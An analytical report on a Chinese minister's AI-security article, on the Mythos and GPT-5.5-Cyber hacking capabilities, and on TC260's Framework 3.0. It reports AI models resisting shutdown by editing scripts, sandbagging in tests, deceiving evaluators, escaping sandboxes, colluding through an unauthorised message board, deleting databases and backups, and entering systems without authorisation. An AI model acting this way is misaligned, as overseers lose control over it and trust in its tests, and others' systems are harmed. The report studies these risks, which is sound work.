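The list of six risks does not support this reading. It has no heading on loss of control, and the Chinese term, 失控, does not appear in it. The closest phrase is "fully automated attack and defence", but an automated attack can do what its operator wants. In the passage on "lobster", the danger is that an outsider takes control of the user's device. In the passage on social governance, Chen worries about who is responsible for automated decisions, which is a problem even when the software works as its owner intended.

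In the sentence about the two models, Chen also attributes the dangerous ability to countries and organisations. He is warning there about misuse, and does not say that Claude Mythos might act against the wishes of the people running it.

Earlier incidents and statements could have supported such a sentence. Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models in Anthropic's July disclosure, and Wang had already raised such incidents. On 6 August, Meng wrote in People's Daily that OpenAI's models had gone out of control (失控) and carried out an intrusion without instructions. This overstates the case, since the testers had set a hacking exercise, though they had not told the models to attack Hugging Face. At the June security conference, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, had warned that agents could bring "loss of control over decisions" (决策失控).

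Chinese officials were therefore familiar with the term, but Chen's list does not include it. The simplest explanation is that an intelligence ministry looks for hostile people, and an AI system that escapes its operators by accident has no foreign agent behind it. Chen may also have finished most of the article before the incidents received much attention.

Chen may still regard loss of control as important. Xi had told the July conference that measures to prevent it must keep pace with the technology, so a mention of it in the eight points of Xi's guidance or in the proposed measures would be unsurprising. But a general instruction to keep AI under human control would be very different from a claim that two named American models were escaping it.

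### How the press reported the article

Colliander connected two subjects by placing them side by side. He first noted that Anthropic's own researchers were warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and that China had included the same scenario in its security frameworks for two years. "At the same time", he continued, the minister had named leading American models as a concrete threat to Chinese infrastructure. Both statements can be true without Chen having linked them, but the headline joined them.

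Rao, writing for Semafor on the same day, paired the article with Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow AI development. He wrote that Beijing had warned of threats to political, economic and social stability "even as" it dismissed those calls. This is a fair summary, but it makes the two positions look more contradictory than they were. Chen had written about security risks, but he argued for more development and more security together, which is consistent with the Foreign Ministry's rejection of a slowdown.

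Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) put hostile use and political security first, as Chen's list did. Stan focused on the cyber threat and the two product names, and called the piece a "rare official article", but signed articles by Chen are not rare, and he had written for this magazine before.

Martin's account in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, is the most careful about what Chen alleged. He says in his first sentence that Chen did not accuse either model of being used in attacks on China. He adds that Chen ignored China's own use of AI in hacking, and that leaked documents appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Martin also notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had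 warned in June that advanced models could change hacking within months. The two sides therefore broadly agree about the technology.

China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, reported the article on 16 September in much less confrontational terms. Its report includes all six risks and the figure of 500 million users, but omits the token figure, the war on Iran, and the references to entity lists and closed ecosystems. It also leaves out the names of the two American models, which appear in the Chinese text on JRJ, and says only that "some countries and organizations" have dangerous abilities.

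The newspaper may have left out the names for diplomatic reasons, though there is no direct evidence of this. Chinese and American officials were due to hold AI talks in New York four days later, Xi was to meet Trump on 24 September, and foreign officials read the newspaper. The editors may also have cut the names to save space.

Chen's motives also have to be inferred. Martin quotes no outside expert on them. In his introduction, Cowhig, who has been translating the ministry's public warnings since at least 2023, emphasises ideological control, espionage and China's determination to keep expanding its use of AI. That reading fits Chen's proposals better than the idea that he mainly wanted to threaten American companies, because most of what he asks for, including stricter reviews, domestic chips and new laws, would have to come from other Chinese officials. Chinese security specialists already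 feared two American models, which gave him a strong argument for these measures.

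## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber: the evidence for Chen's warning

Chen's sentence on hacking contains three claims: AI models now find and exploit software flaws much faster, attacks have become cheaper as a result, and this puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. The public evidence strongly supports the claim about speed. The evidence on cost is mixed, and there is very little on the risk to China.

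### What the two models are

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model's strength in hacking comes from its general skill with software, since a model that can understand and change a complex program can also find its faults. Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day flaws in critical infrastructure before the announcement.

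Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos to the public. It gave access to partners who would use it for defence, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

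Several versions have followed. Only vetted security teams and life scientists may use the latest, which Anthropic describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Chen wrote only "Claude Mythos", so he could have meant any version that existed in September.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a different sort of product from Claude Mythos, on 7 May, two weeks after the general model GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the model mainly to be "more permissive on security-related tasks" and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

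OpenAI offers three levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 get the standard safeguards. Security staff whose identity OpenAI has verified get fewer refusals, so they can study malicious software or check that a fix works. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for a smaller group, including defenders of critical infrastructure, whose work involves attacking systems with the owner's permission to test their security. These users must accept stronger identity checks and closer monitoring.

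Of Chen's two examples, Mythos Preview was therefore a gain in ability, while GPT-5.5-Cyber was mostly a change in which requests the model would accept. GPT-5.5 would have been a more accurate OpenAI example of rising ability. But an intelligence minister has good reason to care about permissions too, because a capable model is of limited use to a hacker if it keeps refusing requests.

### Chinese access

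Neither developer has named a Chinese organisation among its partners. Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing American national security, but they seem to have kept using them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. In July 2026 Beijing warned of security risks in older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised the tool's use in China (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

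Someone from a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, and they refused, according to a New York Times story summarised in TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

Another case, which is disputed, involves indirect access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said a foreign organisation directly linked to China's ruling party had gained access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked its access. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026) cites a Semafor report that concerns about such access were partly why Washington imposed export controls in June. Anthropic took both Mythos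 and Fable offline because of the controls and later restored them with the government's approval.

The restrictions on Mythos also excluded the US Federal Reserve, which lacked access for at least three months after it had called in bank chiefs to warn them about the model, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). But Anthropic also argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Chinese organisations would therefore probably remain excluded even if Anthropic solved the problem of misuse.

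### How much faster the models find and exploit flaws

An attacker has to find a weakness and then work out how to use it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research organisation Epoch AI, treats these skills separately, and the evidence is much better for the second.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

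*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant advance on simulated multi-step attacks, which are close to what Chen meant by linking flaws into attack paths. Mythos Preview completed one simulation in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, a limit that Quinn emphasised in a report for the technology site Digit.

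The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported in the software of 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos appears to explain the increase, but Anthropic's partners were also searching much harder than before, because the company had promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

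Two examples support that doubt. The security startup AISLE found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer tool, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools they had already used. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

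Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. This still helps in practice, because people have to check every report. Chen's phrase "vulnerability industrialisation" fits these findings fairly well, though the process it describes began before Mythos.

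The models have improved a lot since that review. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs. Anthropic now reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber, although each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, more than Mythos 5.1. So by December, the ability Chen warned about was no longer limited to the two products he named.

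### Whether attacks have become cheaper

Chen agrees on this point with the intelligence services of China's rivals. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the heads of the alliance's cybersecurity agencies signed on 22 June, warns that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. CyberScoop reported that the agencies also expected the abilities of the most advanced models to become broadly available within the year, despite developers' efforts to restrict them.

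The agencies' advice was fairly ordinary: connect fewer systems to the internet, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, and practise responding to a breach. These steps would help a Chinese power company as much as an American one.

If attacks had become drastically cheaper, there should be more of them. Martin reported in mid-September that reported flaws had reached record levels since the June warning, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate increase in attacks. This weakens Chen's claim but doesn't refute it, because victims often discover a break-in months later. The rise in reported flaws may also be partly good news, since many of the people reporting them are defenders looking for flaws to repair.

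By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said that checking, reporting and repairing them was now the slowest part of the work. A hospital that takes six months to install an update remains exposed for months to a flaw found in April, and attackers learn about the flaw once the repair is public.

Individual cases support Chen's warning more than the totals do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published days before his article, covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. A lone French-speaking activist used stolen access to Claude for a month to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic argues that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably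 means the attacker is sophisticated.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, and it has some commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI security products. But the details are specific, and they don't make its safeguards look good.

The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are much easier to obtain than Mythos, the model Chen named. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, and those who had Mythos were mostly defenders. The best evidence that AI has made hacking cheaper therefore comes from models that Chen didn't mention.

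### The risk to Chinese infrastructure

There is no public evidence that anyone has used either model against China, but Chinese officials do seem genuinely worried. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that they feared someone could turn the model into an offensive weapon. The Deccan Chronicle article describes officials asking why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes.

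The fear has a reasonable basis. It is discussed in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) by Li Yan, who runs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank that foreign researchers commonly link to the MSS. Li writes that Anthropic's trusted users include the American and British governments. A government that can use the model to search its own systems for flaws could also use it to search a rival's. Whether any government has done so is unknown, and those who knew would have good reason to keep it secret.

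How exposed Chinese systems are also depends on the software they run. Many Chinese companies use Linux and other products that Anthropic's partners maintain, and fixes to those products will usually protect Chinese users who install them. The makers of software that only Chinese organisations use must find the flaws themselves, with whatever models they have. Beijing's drive to replace foreign technology may therefore protect Chinese organisations from American export controls but leave them with software that fewer people check.

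In the best-documented recent case of AI-assisted hacking against Chinese targets, the attackers were probably Chinese. According to Anthropic's September report, the Chinese-speaking group whose members included two undergraduates in Hunan targeted roughly fifty organisations, among them government agencies in several parts of the world. It broke into an education-technology company and took students' personal data, and it entered a retail company's live systems. Anthropic says the operators scanned targets worldwide but concentrated their hands-on efforts "exclusively on domestic China victims".

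Neither company would count as critical infrastructure in the way a power grid would, but the case supports Chen's general point that AI has made Chinese networks easier to attack. It also shows that the attacker does not have to be a foreign government with privileged access to Mythos, although his article would give most readers that impression.

### How Chinese experts received Mythos

The first Chinese reactions connected Mythos with older arguments about American power. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial meetings between the two countries' experts, described the mood in May. Many Chinese participants were more concerned with practical matters such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright than with extreme risks from advanced models. Some asked why Americans who feared such risks didn't begin by regulating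 their own companies. Others thought Washington proposes mutual limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large.

Li made the fullest version of the political argument in June. He described Anthropic's selective release as an "exclusive AI club" that keeps most countries away from the most advanced technology, and said it strengthened American technological hegemony. He wrote that China's national security would face "grave threats" if other countries cut it off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards. His solution was for China to develop technology it controls.

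Li's argument is close to what Chen wrote three months later, but Li treats hacking and monopoly as one problem, while Chen lists them as separate risks. Li argues that exclusive control of the model is so valuable because the model can penetrate banks, energy and telecoms. He is weaker on motive, because he treats the restrictions as an attempt to preserve a lead and mentions Anthropic's fear of misuse only as the company's explanation. The September report suggests that the fear was justified, since people did misuse the weaker models.

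Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 used the most dramatic language. In his June speech calling for a Chinese Mythos, he described the American model as the AI era's "cyber nuclear weapon" before recommending his own company's product, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026).

The nuclear comparison conveys the fear of being the side without the weapon, but it is otherwise misleading. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a model can also strengthen defences, because finding a flaw helps to fix it. Model capabilities also spread much faster than nuclear weapons, which remain scarce because they require rare materials. Estimates that Geopolitechs collected in May put Chinese models only about six to twelve months behind.

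Chinese companies were already trying to close that gap. The AI laboratory DeepSeek, which had relied on its founder's personal wealth, raised $7.4 billion from outside investors. Three people familiar with the founder's thinking told The Information that the release of Mythos Preview had changed his mind about taking outside money.

### China's own hacking and its denials

Chen wrote about AI-assisted attacks on China but not by China. Beijing denies carrying out hacking operations, although researchers in Western governments and companies have attributed attacks to it. According to Martin, the leaked documents on the Chinese rehearsal platform suggest that its builders may also have wanted to train AI to support attacks.

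Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Outsiders can't fully check this attribution because Anthropic holds most of the evidence.

The company was more cautious about the group in Hunan. It called the operation espionage and said that some of the material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it did not say that the Chinese government had directed the work. One of the two students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. That could indicate a link to the state, or the two may just have been ambitious students building a portfolio.

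Chinese laboratories also appear to have obtained some of Claude's abilities without permission. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's accusation that seven of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, used illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The largest operation, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Three American agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese companies the same week.

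This makes Chen's list of dangers incomplete and helps to explain why Anthropic refuses to give Chinese organisations its strongest model. His warning can still be true, because a country can, like the United States, both carry out cyberattacks and be vulnerable to them.

### Open-weight and closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI keep Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber closed, while Chinese laboratories are among the main supporters of open-weight models. Each side can argue that its approach is safer for models with strong hacking skills.

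The case for keeping such models closed depends on the developer's ability to control their use after release. Anthropic was able to find the group in Hunan, ban its accounts and warn others because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's systems. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, outsiders might not have found out. A closed release can also give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and it used the time to let the makers of important software look for flaws first.

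That control is imperfect. Anthropic's own report shows that criminals steal customers' access to closed models. Axios reported that Amazon's chief executive had warned the US Treasury that users could bypass the safeguards on Mythos and Fable. In early June, Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models with such abilities. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the best tools, far more than the roughly 200 it had invited by then.

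One argument for open models is that organizations can use them without an invitation. A water company in Indonesia or a bank in Shanghai can download an open-weight model, search its own software for flaws and keep the results private, and no foreign company or government can stop the work halfway. The June export controls gave Beijing evidence for this argument. Lo (2026) wrote in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting off non-Americans would draw the world's attention to Chinese alternatives. AISLE's results also suggest that many defenders searching at the same time can find a lot of flaws, even with modest models.

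Its weakness is that attackers get the model on the same day as defenders and usually need less time to use it. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the water company has to find the important ones, fix them and install the fixes without interrupting the supply. The developer also cannot withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected.

Restricting access for a time is probably safer when a model is well ahead of all others, because it lets software makers repair products that billions of people use, including people in China. Once several companies have models of similar strength, the restrictions protect much less and mainly inconvenience the defenders who are left out. Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months suggests that such a lead may be short.

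A Chinese bank worried about Mythos can't hope to be invited to use it, as an American bank can. Chinese defenders benefit from closed American models only indirectly, through repairs that others make using them, so it is reasonable for them to prefer open models even if closed ones are somewhat safer for the world as a whole.

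## What Framework 3.0 says about loss of control

On 14 September, the day after Chen's article appeared, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a long document on AI risks. TC260 discusses loss of control, which is missing from Chen's list, in the preface, the principles and the classification of risks. It treats loss of control partly as a worry about the future and partly as something that has already happened in tests.

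### Origin and status

TC260 presented Framework 3.0 in Jinan, Shandong province. Xinhua lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafting bodies. The document is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

The document contains a 48-page Chinese text followed by an English version. TC260 had wanted foreign readers from the start. It issued version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 partly to build consensus among governments, international organisations and companies, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European standards project in China.

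In the preface, TC260 says it based Framework 3.0 on the two earlier versions and does not mention Chen's article. Its wording is much closer to Wang Lihong's briefing of 1 September. Like Wang, TC260 writes that AI is moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks", and that defences with fixed rules are failing. The framework must have been nearly finished by then, and the CAC was guiding the work, so Wang was probably drawing on a draft. That would link the regulator to its own standards committee, but it is not evidence of coordination with the intelligence ministry.

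### Automated attacks and AI that improves itself

TC260 writes in the preface that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, larger and more intelligent, and that this will change the traditional contest between attackers and defenders. As AI systems connect to more machines, dangers from cyberspace also spread into the physical world.

TC260 also raises a more distant problem, asking whether the speed and direction of AI's self-improvement could go beyond what people can foresee and control. It calls for vigilance, and says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development because models learn, optimise and improve themselves "recursively". For example, if a laboratory uses a model to write the training code for its successor, and the successor is better at that job, the model after that may arrive sooner and be better still.

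The preface gives no evidence for the claim that this acceleration has begun and sets no threshold at which a laboratory should stop. In the introduction to its principles, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority", though it also wants research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. The first principle lists threats to human survival among the risks that require timely action, but TC260 does not conclude that companies should develop AI more slowly.

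The fifth principle, 1.5, is officially titled in English "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". Under it, TC260 calls for stronger measures against prominent risks such as agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. All of this closely follows Xi's speech in July. Although developers can monitor their own models, much of this work, such as passing laws, falls to the state.

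In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Version 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and introduced the principle on preventing loss of control. In version 3.0, the principle refers to agents, and TC260 describes behavior that developers have already seen.

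*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, along with concern about abuse of open-source models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained the new principle with a scenario of "AI breaking loose", which is probably the source of the phrase in some of the September headlines.

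### Where loss of control appears in the risk classes

TC260 divides AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from faults in the technology, such as a model that invents facts. Application risks arise when people use AI, including when they misuse it. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. (The translators call this last class "secondary" in one chapter title and "derivative" in another, but the Chinese word, 衍生, is the same.)

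TC260 lists escape from human control among the derivative risks when it introduces the classification. But it describes closely related dangers more concretely in the other two classes.

TC260 describes loss of control most clearly in an entry on "behaviour departing from expectations" (行为偏离预期), which it lists among the inherent risks. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety measures. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A model could do all this without being conscious or hating anybody, just by pursuing its task in ways its operators did not allow.

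TC260 adds a box of examples, which it attributes to industry reports:

- Some models received an order to shut down and kept working, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done to get a better assessment.
- Some used flaws or configuration mistakes in a test environment to get out and break into real outside systems, in order to improve their test scores.

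The last example fits the American incidents, and TC260 describes them more accurately than Wang did because it mentions configuration mistakes. Its description covers cases in which a tester had left the connection open as well as those in which a model broke out. The closest match is OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. According to 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by state television, a United Nations scientific panel reviewed the breach a week after the release and concluded that the agents had crossed the barriers between them, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating.

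The shutdown example is the most alarming and the one readers most need details about. A model that edits a shutdown script has disobeyed an order, but its operators may still be able to cancel its access or switch off the machine. TC260 doesn't say in the box how often this happened, under what conditions, or whether people then stopped the model by other means.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests harder to trust. For example, a model given twenty hacking tasks might recognise the test and deliberately fail seventeen. The developer may then release it with weak safeguards because it seems unable to do much harm.

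### Agents, robots and attacks without an attacker

TC260 lists agents first among the application risks and groups their problems into four kinds: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tools, and memory. An agent may have more permissions than its job requires, or someone may steal its login details. It may misunderstand an instruction and follow the wrong plan. An outsider may tamper with a tool the agent uses, or plant false information in its long-term memory that affects its decisions weeks later.

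Many of these entries concern outsiders who manipulate an agent, so they overlap with ordinary cybersecurity. The entry on planning also covers mistakes an agent makes by itself because of its design or a change in its surroundings.

Framework 3.0 covers robots and other machines with AI in them under a separate heading. The risks TC260 lists there include a surgical robot misreading its sensor data and one machine in a group running out of control and spreading the fault to the rest.

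The section on cybersecurity matters most for the dispute about American models, because TC260 separates two dangers that Wang had combined. The first entry covers misuse, which is essentially what Chen had warned about. TC260 says that attackers can now give instructions in ordinary language and have AI carry out complex attacks. The third entry covers an agent that has a legitimate task but violates the rules, forms the intention to attack on its own and breaks into a system. TC260 says that in serious cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

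The entry between them is about defence. TC260 says that the uneven development of AI is upsetting the balance of cybersecurity capabilities, but does not say which countries are ahead. The claim recalls Zhou Hongyi's fear that foreigners would see the flaws in Chinese systems first.

A second box explains how an error in a model's reasoning becomes an attack. Users give agents permission to access networks, run programs and handle files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, its sandbox isolation and live monitoring are all inadequate, the system may carry out a faulty decision directly, whereas a chatbot with the same fault would only produce faulty text.

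### Unnamed models and the complaint about supply chains

TC260 names no company, model or country in the box about shutdown, deception and break-ins, and the second box refers only to "advanced models". Readers who had followed the news would think of OpenAI and Anthropic, but leaving out names also spares Chinese developers. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260 therefore had good reason to treat the problem as one with the technology in general.

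TC260 does repeat the complaint about export controls. It accuses "certain countries" (个别国家), the phrase Wang had used, of exploiting technological monopolies and export controls to hold back others' development and "maliciously" cut the global AI supply chain. It says this creates a serious risk that supplies of chips, software, tools and services will stop.

This entry is oddly placed among the inherent risks, next to faulty chips and insecure software components. An American licensing rule isn't a fault in an AI system, although it can still prevent a Chinese data centre from buying a replacement chip. TC260 makes the accusation in one sentence and doesn't connect it to hacking or loss of control. The entry also omits Wang's claims about false test reports and foreign values in training data.

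### What TC260 asks developers to do

The countermeasures in section 3 follow the same three classes as the risks. TC260 gives the measures against derivative risks only about a page of the Chinese text, while its framework for managing the risks of agents, in Appendix 2, takes up nine pages. Page counts are a crude measure, but TC260 seems to have had far more practical advice about agents in use today than about a future AI that seeks power.

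TC260 distinguishes the responsibilities of model developers, service providers and users, and has separate guidelines for research, deployment, operation and use. This division makes sense for agents because a laboratory can train a model to respect limits, but only the company that installs it decides which files it may open.

According to state television's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should build safety requirements into every stage from design to withdrawal, and be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told the programme that testing should continue throughout a system's life and change as the technology changes. He described combining companies' own assessments with third-party checks and with reviews and spot checks by regulators.

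The rules for agents also build on the government's guidelines of 8 May, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a separate subject of regulation. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

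These steps could have helped in April, when a coding agent from Cursor, running on Claude, deleted the live database and related backups of the software company PocketOS, as Hu and Qin (2026) recount in *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？*. The company later recovered the data. An alarm might have caught the first deletion, and requiring a person to approve deletions would have given someone the chance to prevent it. Recovery is much easier if the agent has no access to the backups.

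Section 4 also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let a company try out a new product under supervision and tolerate some mistakes. These are different from the closed test environments that models have escaped. The proposal reflects TC260's wish to encourage innovation, but it could become a problem if officials tolerate mistakes by an agent that can reach systems outside the trial.

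### Grading an agent that finds software flaws

Framework 3.0 says safety measures should match the level of risk. Principle 1.2 lists three dimensions for grading risk: where people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. Appendix 1 covers how to do the grading.

A power company might use an agent that searches its 300 servers for flaws every night and repairs them. The agent has system-level permissions, so it can change or delete almost anything on those machines. The setting points to a high grade because a mistake could interrupt the electricity supply. The level of intelligence also points to a high grade because the agent plans long tasks and decides for itself which flaws to follow up. The scale is modest while one company uses the agent, but it would rise sharply if a supplier sold the same agent to every grid operator in the country.

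Principle 1.2 has no formula for combining the three factors. An assessor who averaged them might give the agent a middling grade because only one company uses it. Basing the grade on the setting would be more sensible, since one company's servers are enough to cause a blackout.

The agent's permissions may be the most dangerous thing about it. TC260 covers permissions in the classification, not as a separate dimension, and warns there about excessive authorisation and about agents that can run programs and handle files. Suitable precautions would be to give the agent read-only access for searches, have it try each repair on a copy of the system, and require it to ask an engineer before changing a live server. The engineer would also need a stop control that the agent couldn't alter.

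One weakness of grading by setting is that an agent may leave the setting its users chose. At the 2026 China National Computer Congress, the Tsinghua professor Xu Ke described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data, according to Li Xinling (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*. An assessor would probably have given that exercise a low grade because it involved one student and an isolated environment.

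In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website for health insurance statistics in June without authorisation and opened files that were not public, 央视新闻 reported. The grade for an agent with strong hacking skills and wide permissions should therefore reflect the systems it could reach as well as the one it is supposed to work on.

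### How TC260's risks compare with Chen's

Both TC260 and Chen warn that AI makes hacking easier, that foreign export controls threaten China's technology, and that AI systems can leak secrets. Their other shared concerns include poisoned data, bias, and uncertainty about who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

TC260 lists several risks from AI systems acting by themselves that Chen does not. These include models that deceive testers, refuse orders or begin an attack without instructions, AI that improves itself, and robots that injure people.

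Chen, by contrast, names two American products and gives political security and war their own headings. TC260 sorts dangers into three classes by how they arise, so neither subject has its own class. TC260 still covers political concerns. It includes national security among the interests that AI must not harm, and it worries about models producing "illegal information", which in China can include attacks on the political system.

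Chen and TC260 also criticize closed models for different reasons. Chen lists closed-source ecosystems as a method of monopoly. TC260 complains that the makers of closed models alone design the safety rules, which outsiders can't easily check and users can't adjust. It is equally blunt about open models, saying that people can weaken or remove their safeguards and that developers can't repair every downloaded copy. This is fairly candid, since China's laboratories are major suppliers of open models.

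The differences are mostly what one would expect between an intelligence ministry, which looks for enemies, and a standards committee, which looks for faults. Some news coverage obscured them. On 14 September, The Straits Times reported Chen's warning about the two American models under a headline about AI escaping human control, then described the regulators' work on that risk. The text kept the two concerns separate, but a reader who saw only the headline would attribute TC260's concern to Chen.

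### Why agents have their own category

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says the main reason is that the technology has changed. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he says that what agents do in virtual space now affects the real world. He calls the separate treatment of agents and robots a "structural shift" in how China governs AI.

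Li Zhongrui, a researcher at the security organisation DARKNAVY, told Hu and Qin that the risk had moved from AI saying the wrong thing to AI doing the wrong thing. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent has tools, a network connection and account permissions, and can take many steps without anyone checking each one.

Running many agents at once adds to the problem. An independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Later agents reused what earlier ones had left on the board. A company that monitors each agent separately could miss this kind of cooperation.

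Chinese specialists disagree somewhat about the main danger. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, told the congress he never worries about how bad an agent is, because agents are clever but naive and very easy to mislead. He added that the ambiguity of natural language makes it hard to set exact limits. On this view, the priority is to stop outsiders from tricking agents. Li Zhongrui stressed that in some of the recent incidents nobody had ordered an attack, and the model had chosen to cheat for a higher score. TC260's separate entries cover both dangers, which is sensible because a filter against malicious instructions doesn't help when there are none.

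A speaker at the congress proposed four limits, all simpler than anything in TC260's classification. Under these limits, AI may plan but not rewrite its final goal, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, use resources but not acquire more, and use tools but not extend its own permissions. The rules are clear, but an engineer would still have to make them work on a model that is good at finding ways around restrictions.

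### Guidance without penalties

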